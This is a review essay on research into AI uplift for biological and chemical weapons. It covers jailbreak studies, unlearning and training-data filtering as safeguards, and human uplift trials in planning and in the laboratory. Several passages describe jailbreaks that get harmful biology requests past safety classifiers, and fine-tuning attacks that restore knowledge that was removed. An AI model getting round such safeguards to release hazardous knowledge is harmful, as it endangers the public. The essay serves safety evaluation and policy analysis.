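Newer models lose much less accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models at Anthropic. They used five sets of science questions, including WMDP biology, the text questions from VCT, and GPQA Diamond, whose questions are very hard and require a lot of reasoning. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even after a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on average on every set of questions than the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Having to jailbreak the newest model would therefore have set an attacker back by less than the difference between two models released within about a year of each other.

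Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern. In their tests, the largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues included many complicated jailbreaks that the weaker Claude models could not follow. The stronger models followed them and still had enough capacity to answer the question. The Llama models all date from 2024 and may have been below the level at which greater capability starts to reduce the loss of accuracy.

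The average also understates what a capable attacker could get, because attackers don't pick jailbreaks at random. Under the strongest jailbreak in the study, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. On three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, the same jailbreak got between 23 and 25 of 25 harmful biology requests (92% to 100%) past the classifiers. The team measured accuracy only on ordinary science questions, so the study does not directly establish that the answers to the harmful requests were correct.

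The study's scoring method also makes jailbroken models look better than they might be in practice. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and reported the one that scored highest, which they could identify because they had the answers. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which way of asking produced it, although practising on public questions would help.

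The loss also depends on the type of task, averaging 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond across all the models. Reasoning before answering raised scores by only one percentage point on WMDP, compared with 25 points on GPQA Diamond, so WMDP is mostly a test of recall. In an early experiment on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between reasoning and larger losses as suggestive, because they had only five sets of questions and these differed in other ways.

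The second premise of the argument for concern, that a jailbreak releases the model's knowledge intact, is therefore nearly true of the strongest Claude models on factual questions. It is less certain for long tasks, which may be where a novice needs the most help. Zhu and colleagues recommend that when developers argue a model is safe to release, they not rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

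### Why developers test unrestricted models

Testing an unrestricted model shows roughly the most that any jailbreak could release, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. A jailbreak can get a model to use the knowledge and skill it already has, but has no obvious way to add more. A developer could instead test every known jailbreak, but that estimate would be out of date as soon as somebody found a better one.

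This upper bound is most useful when the result is reassuring, because people who do no better with an unrestricted model than with a search engine are unlikely to do better with a jailbroken one. If the unrestricted model helps much more than a search engine, the developer still has to find out how much of that help a jailbreak would preserve and how hard the jailbreak would be to find. The 2026 results suggest that strong models will often help about as much when jailbroken as when unrestricted.

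Nikolić and colleagues found little sign that refusal training itself does damage that would remain after the refusals were removed. A small Llama model they trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before the training. Their best jailbreaks also recovered almost all of the original accuracy in the subjects the models had learned to refuse.

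The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. If the testers give the model poor instructions or no search tools, an attacker who provides better instructions or adds those tools could exceed their result. An attacker can also train an open-weight model on new material, which may add knowledge the unrestricted version never had. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs to test what a model could do after more training, as well as what it can do at release.

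Few outsiders can run such tests on closed models, because companies don't want unrestricted versions to circulate. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to these versions. Some do. OpenAI, for example, let SecureBio test GPT-6 Astra without refusals.

### Unlearning

If a model has no hazardous knowledge, a jailbreak can't release any. For this reason, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method alongside WMDP.

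When a model reads a text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has made of the text so far. The method retrains the model so that these numbers change for hazardous text and stay the same for ordinary text. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, and here the loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖² over hazardous texts

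retain loss = average of ‖new(x) − old(x)‖² over ordinary texts

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

old(x) is the original model's activations on a text x at one chosen layer, and new(x) is the same for the model being retrained. The direction h is meant to point away from knowledge. To find it, the team gave the original model one sentence saying it was a novice in a subject and another saying it was an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The number c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets how much weight to give to keeping everything else unchanged.

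For biology, the hazardous texts were research papers, including those the team had used to write the WMDP questions, and the ordinary texts came from Wikipedia. The method did not use the questions themselves, but the material it removed closely matched the test.

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Yi-34B, one of the better open-weight models of the time, with these results:

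| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The method brought the model's biology score close to chance and lowered its general knowledge score by about four points on average, but the losses were large in the subjects nearest to the target. The model's score on ordinary virology questions also fell almost to chance, so it would have been nearly useless to a student of infectious disease. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed it partly to their choice of ordinary texts. An encyclopedia contains little that would help the method separate harmless virology from the hazardous kind.

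The unlearned model did resist one automated jailbreak. The attack got the original Yi-34B to answer a hazardous biology question in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The team tried only one question in each subject, so this is weak evidence of general resistance. The gibberish also suggests that unlearning disrupted the model's processing of such questions rather than erasing the knowledge, since a novice asked about influenza would say something simple or wrong in normal sentences.

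Further training restored the cybersecurity score of a smaller unlearned model, which is another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues did not run this test for biology. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public. They had designed it for closed models, where the company controls any further training and could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted virologists.

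Researchers have kept improving unlearning, often with the same closed setting in mind. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the original network untouched and puts all the changes in small add-ons between its layers. It calculates the changes so that they have little effect on the activations for material the model should keep, to reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. Removing the add-ons restores the original model, so a company could serve two kinds of customer from one model. But the add-ons would give no protection if the company published the model in that form, because anyone could remove them.

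### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove the hazardous texts before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of documents with very little computation. In the second stage, a small language model classified the remaining documents by whether they were actually about the sensitive topics. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4%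 of the documents in the main part of training.

The filtered models scored at about chance on WMDP biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately, a format that removes most of the shortcuts in the multiple-choice version. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

The filter's effect on knowledge of harmless biology is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. The filter was also most likely to do harm in those subjects, as unlearning did in 2024. A filter that discards documents for mentioning pathogens twice will lose a lot of ordinary medicine, and the published averages would not show that loss.

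The main advantage of filtering was that its effect lasted through further training. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which, like the method in the WMDP paper, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats had no effect on the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking, which shows that circuit breaking had not removed the knowledge.

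Still, 300 million tokens is not much text. It is about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens the models originally learned from. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is within reach of a small company or a determined hobbyist. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They argue that the harder part would be collecting good training material, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This is plausible for secret or scattered knowledge, but less convincing for the material in their own experiment, which was largely published papers. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting dangerous material relates to how well a model learns from it.

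Filtering does not stop a model from using a passage included in its prompt, such as the abstract of a biology paper. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, and a model with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer.

Filtering also does little to make a model unwilling to help. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, but can learn specialised facts only from the few documents that contain them. On this view, a filtered model might agree to help with a weapon and then get the science wrong.

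All of these models were small and had little training by commercial standards. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the standard version of WMDP biology, so the filter had much less knowledge to remove than it would in a model that scores 90%. A stronger model might also infer some of the missing facts from the biology it still had.

### Newer results and open-weight models

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that filtering may work at least as well in larger models, although neither tested a model close to the size of the leading ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined specialised biological models, which learn from protein sequences much as chat models learn from text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins without harming their performance on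 other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering matters for these models because developers usually publish their weights.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data and also repeatedly adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting medical text, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text in later training as a model that had only been filtered before it could predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. If the same held for biological threats, an attacker who needed 300 million tokens to restore a filtered model would need more than 6 billion, and might have trouble finding that much relevant text. But medicine is a huge subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and suppressing a narrow part of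 virology without damaging the rest could be much harder.

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because the other safeguards stop working once the weights are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. One reason is that researchers don't know which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes controlling training data as promising but unfinished.

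Timing is a bigger practical problem. A developer has to filter before training, which for a large model means deciding months ahead and paying for a new training run if the filter turns out to be wrong. Filtering also doesn't change models that are already public. The best open-weight models of 2026 score about twice as high as expert virologists on SecureBio's tests. Someone looking for help with a weapon would choose one of those over a new model that knows no virology, unless the new model's other abilities made up for the gap.

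Filtering one open model therefore protects the public mainly against the improvements its developer would otherwise have added. That protection could still be very valuable if models keep getting better, but only if most leading open developers filter too. A developer who filters also loses some customers in medicine and biotechnology to competitors who don't. A closed developer can reduce that loss by giving trusted scientists access to a separate database of sensitive papers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A developer who publishes the weights can't limit this benefit to scientists, since anyone could give the model the same papers.

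Work on removing chemical knowledge is further behind, since both Li and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues left chemistry out. In the 2024 results, Yi-34B lost most of its biology score but only about four points in chemistry, which hints that the two subjects are largely separate. A developer who removes dangerous biology from a model should therefore expect most of its knowledge of toxic chemicals to remain.

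## Studies of people answering questions and writing plans

Since 2023, researchers have tested how much a model's answers help people by giving some participants a model, leaving others with only the internet, and comparing their written work. Depending on the study, participants answer questions that have known answers or write attack plans that experts grade. These studies are the most direct evidence on the third premise, that a person does better with the model than with a search engine. They can't test the fourth, because participants don't handle any materials.

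### The first two studies

The research organisation RAND ran the earliest of these controlled studies, using two chat models from the summer of 2023 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

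Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility in their own field. RAND combined the two results into a single score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, because an attack fails if either half fails.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But 12 teams are too few to show that the models made no difference. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. No plan scored high enough to be labelled satisfactory.

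Differences between teams affected scores more than access to a model did. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds to the original 12 and gave all three a model. Two had little experience of biology or chat models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest. The third team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its strong biology to careful reading of published papers, not to the model. The graders also did not discuss this team's plan in a final round, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

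The study tested models with their safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time getting past refusals and checking its answers. The study therefore measured how much help people could get from models with safeguards, which may be much less than unrestricted models would have given.

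OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version without refusals, and the students with it used the standard one. Participants had up to five hours to work alone on five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. The human graders did not know which answers had involved the model.

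On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. People with the model worked no faster and rated the tasks no easier.

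The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version of GPT-4 never refused. The study can't separate these explanations. Students spent time trying to get around the safeguards, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The gain in completeness is also hard to interpret, because a model writes long lists, while someone searching the web may not write down everything they find.

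OpenAI questioned whether statistical significance was the right test. Researchers correct for multiple comparisons to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but in a safety test it may be worse to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm. With about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects and could easily have missed a moderate one, so its headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" is hard to justify. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results. RAND had studied only planning but concluded that chat models do not increase the risk of an attack.

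### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which Gupta and colleagues list among earlier studies. Its results changed in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

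The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. It compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. It omitted OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which was 18 months old by then.

*Claude 4*, a guide that reproduces figures from the model's system card, reports that the internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high. Gupta and colleagues give a ratio of 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

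Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. It also had a second, higher threshold, the fivefold improvement that Ho and Berg criticised. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below both, but Anthropic judged it close enough to 2.8 to count in favour of stricter protections.

That caution was reasonable, because one person's score can substantially change a ratio based on so few people. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have reached the 2.8 threshold. In a group of 8 to 10, one much weaker plan could lower the average that much. Whether chance could explain the whole 38-point gap depends on what the 13 points represent. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if they are 95% margins or the ordinary spread of scores between people, but the result is borderline if they are standard errors.

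A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. People with Opus 4 made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the internet group. But Anthropic separately found that both Claude 4 models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers, as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. Anthropic calls its trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence.

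Later trials tested people with more training. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 for ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3, included a virology trial. PhD-level biologists who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial of 33 people with similar training. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

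### Novices with several models

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT and SecureBio's other written tests. Participants in the model group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, several versions of Claude and other models, and could compare the models' answers. The safeguards were on. Participants had between 90 minutes and 13 hours, depending on the task.

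The 57 people were split between two different experiments. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered all the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, with or without models. The results on written questions therefore come from only ten people, though each answered dozens of questions.

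| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts with internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, not the share of correct answers:

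odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% with models, so accuracy more than doubled even at the low end.

VCT's strict marking makes the difference between people with and without models look even larger. Assuming, as before, that each question has seven independent statements, the VCT scores would correspond to judging 65% of statements correctly without models and 83% with them, compared with 50% by guessing. Hours of searching evidently helped the control group little, and some of them wrote that the papers they found were too technical to understand.

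Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, all but MBCT. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could spend 90 minutes on each question in VCT, HPCT and MBCT. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time and also test experts with models.

On most tests, people using models did worse than the models alone. About 83% of participants mentioned checking a model's output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one, so a benchmark score can overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

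Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, are weak evidence of an exception. People with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so the gap is about one question. A few participants had also found some of the questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on that test early.

The study's most quoted finding about safeguards is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information, but nobody asked them about this directly. Instead, a language model read the participants' notes and found no complaint about safeguards in 89.6% of cases. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, made a stronger claim in its own summary, saying that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful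 barriers".

The automatic coding also looks unreliable. It recorded refusals by a model for 22% of the control group, who had no models. The percentages for the model group all fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once. More importantly, many of the questions gave a model little reason to refuse. VCT, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A lack of complaints about such questions is poor evidence that safeguards would fail against someone asking for help with a weapon.

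### Plans for four kinds of weapon

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported a much larger study of planning, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their paper refers to both 527 participants and 527 "red teams", which mean the same thing if, as it seems, each participant wrote a separate plan. The group sizes it lists add up to 531, but the difference is too small to affect the results.

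Each scenario specified the attacker, target, agent and budget. This made the plans easy to compare but excluded any help a model might give in making those choices. People had six hours on the first day, and those who returned to revise their plans with the model had another four on the second.

At least two technical experts and two experts on security or terrorism graded each plan, and another joined if the first two in either field disagreed widely. In all, 67 people graded plans. Staff removed phrases that would have shown which plans were written with the model, but some graders may still have guessed. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists.

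Gupta and colleagues tested an unnamed pre-release version of the model, before Amazon added protections in response to the results. They do not state whether this version could refuse requests. The estimates in the table are averages for plans that involved the model, and "delivery" means getting the weapon or nuclear material to its intended location.

| Domain | People | Plans with expert-level instructions | Chance of delivery, technical experts (new plans / revised plans) | Chance of delivery, operational experts (new plans / revised plans) | Material uplift |
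|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 28% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | 7% / 7% | 21% / 29% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | 28% / 17% | 21% / 28% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | 8% / 9% | 14% / 14% | No |

Only the radiological plans met the study's criteria for material uplift, which require a large and statistically significant gain both when people write a plan and when they revise one. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests, the model no longer met the criteria for material uplift.

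Experts rated the instructions in 69% of the chemical plans as at least as good as an expert's, but technical graders gave the same plans only about an 11% chance of delivering the weapon. The model may have explained individual steps well without helping people notice what was missing from the overall plan.

The negative result in biology does not rule out a severalfold increase in the chance of delivery, the measure closest to real danger. Technical graders gave biological plans that involved the model an average 7% chance of delivery, so the gain on that measure would have missed the ten-point minimum even if they had given the other plans no chance. Biology could still have qualified on other measures, such as the accuracy of each stage, but it did not.

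Sample size also limits what the study could find. In biology, it compared 49 people who planned with the model from the start to 90 who did not have it. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person). The correction for multiple comparisons makes smaller gaps even harder to detect. The study is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in biological planning, but not against a modest one.

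### The human evidence on chemistry

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and the other, Anthropic's 2024 trial, mixed several kinds of weapon. Most of the controlled evidence on whether a model helps someone plan a chemical attack therefore comes from the 137 people in the chemical groups of Gupta and colleagues' own study.

They found no uplift for the science. A likely reason is that everyone in these groups had passed a college chemistry course, and those without the model may have found similar material by searching. It is also possible that clear explanations did not solve the difficult parts of the task.

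Plans improved operationally, meaning in the practical parts of an attack and in avoiding the authorities, when people revised them with the model. The gain came close to the threshold for material uplift but did not meet it. The extra time on the second day may explain some of the gain, and the results in the other domains give this explanation some support. Operational experts gave revised plans a higher chance of delivery than new ones, by 11 points in chemistry, 8 in biology and 7 in the radiological domain, while technical experts saw no such improvement in any domain. This comparison is only suggestive because different people wrote the new and revised plans. A second control group that revised its plans with a search engine would settle the question.

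Gupta and colleagues also compared the chemical plans with 387 past chemical plots from a database of such incidents. Of those plots, 11 (about 3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Technical graders gave plans that involved the model an 11% chance of doing so. This comparison does not measure uplift, because it leaves out the plans that people wrote without the model.

The graders' estimates are also hard to reconcile with the record of past plots. Attackers used a chemical agent in 55% of them, and about one in 20 of those attacks caused 100 casualties. The graders thought that only 11% of the plans would reach delivery, but that nearly all of those would cause mass casualties. Many past attackers may have had smaller aims, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, the estimates are more useful for comparing plans than for predicting outcomes.

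### Why the results differ

Converting each gain into a percentage of the scoring range makes the studies easier to compare. RAND's scale runs from 1 to 9, so a gain of 0.8 points is 10% of the range.

| Study | Task | Safeguards | Change with the model, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Planning, 12 teams | On | −3% |
| OpenAI, students | Written tasks | On | +3% |
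| OpenAI, biologists | Written tasks | Off | +10% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Planning | Off | +38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, VCT | Questions | On | +23% |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology and chemistry | Planning | Not stated | No material uplift |

Some of the disagreement is about what to call a result. The biologists in OpenAI's study gained 9.8% of the scale before rounding, almost exactly the minimum that Gupta and colleagues require, and OpenAI called the gain mild. RAND reported no significant difference, but its confidence interval extended to a gain of about the same size. Anthropic's 38-point gain was far above the minimum, but its trial could not have shown material uplift under the 2026 rule because nobody revised a plan.

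Better models probably explain much of the change between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic argues this, noting that RAND used a similar design with much weaker models. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, used a different marking scheme and gave individuals days to work, whereas RAND gave teams weeks. Any of these differences could have changed the result. Newer models also can't explain why the 2026 study found so little in biology, unless Amazon's unnamed model was weaker than Claude Opus 4.

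An answer key is consistent, so a study that uses one can detect a smaller effect with the same number of people. Experts grading a plan often disagree, which can hide a real gain. But they can notice that a plan leaves out an essential step, while an answer key covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

This points to a more basic difference between answering questions and planning, which is that someone planning an attack has to work out what the problems are. A VCT question describes the problem and lists the statements, so a person can paste it straight into a chat model. A novice planning an attack may never ask about the problem that matters.

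The long virology design task in the study by Zhang and colleagues was closer to planning than their other tests. It was also the only one of the eight sets on which people with models did no better than the control group. They scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect the models added so little because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and didn't have to search for it.

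If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and explaining the right source, and people who already know the literature should gain less. Anthropic's trials suggest otherwise, since PhD-level biologists who knew the field still scored far higher with a model.

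## Studies of novices in the laboratory

The studies of questions and plans ended when participants submitted their writing. In a laboratory, someone with correct instructions can still contaminate a sample, misread an instrument or choose the wrong material. The fourth premise of the argument for concern is that a model still helps under these conditions. Researchers test this premise by having novices attempt harmless tasks that use some of the same techniques as dangerous work, with or without a model, and measuring what they produce. Few teams have run such trials, and the only large one so far took place in 2025.

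### Early pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a preliminary trial in which eight people attempted fairly basic laboratory work, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the trial is almost uninformative about uplift. The results led Anthropic to suspect that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, at least for simple procedures.

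Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, set a harder task. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

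Experts also gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper describes one additional success in the control group, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

In an early version of the study, the team watched volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. Its answers often included an instruction to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team saw fewer such errors with o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

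Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that tests of statistical significance don't make sense for studies like this, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They recommended instead keeping detailed records of each step and choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model. Detailed records are useful in any trial, but with five people in each group, they can't separate the effect of the model from the aptitude of the people who were assigned it.

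The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no success rates, so readers can't tell how many people would have succeeded without a model. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about.

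### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the large trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having hardly worked in a laboratory.

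An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use chat models as well. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025. The model group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers off. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using chat models. The team blocked all known chat models for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

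Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Together, three core tasks modeled how someone could make a virus from a known genetic sequence. People had to keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The team also made sure that the materials from different tasks could not be combined into anything dangerous.

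The design guarded against several kinds of bias. Hong and colleagues registered the trial and its main outcome before it began. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. When it made this change, nobody analysing the data knew who had used the models.

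The percentages below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
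| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group did so (P = 0.759), so the trial found no significant benefit from the models.

The models' effect came closest to statistical significance in growing cells, where the P-value was 0.059, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would give a P-value of about 0.1. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

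Other results make it more likely that the model helped people grow cells. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance requirement, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This comparison is slightly less reliable than one that includes everyone, because having a model might affect who keeps attending.

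The other gaps in the table are small and hard to interpret separately. People could start producing the virus only after they had kept cells alive, so an advantage in cell culture could carry over to virus production. The RNA task opened in session 23, which left everyone less time for it.

The table also shows how much individual ability mattered. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for the three tasks. For the internet group, that product is about 1%, but 6.6% finished, so the same few people must have tended to succeed at several tasks. In growing cells, participants with higher nonverbal reasoning scores did better by about the same amount in both groups, so there was no sign that the models helped weaker participants catch up.

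### What nine completions can rule out

The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the internet group.

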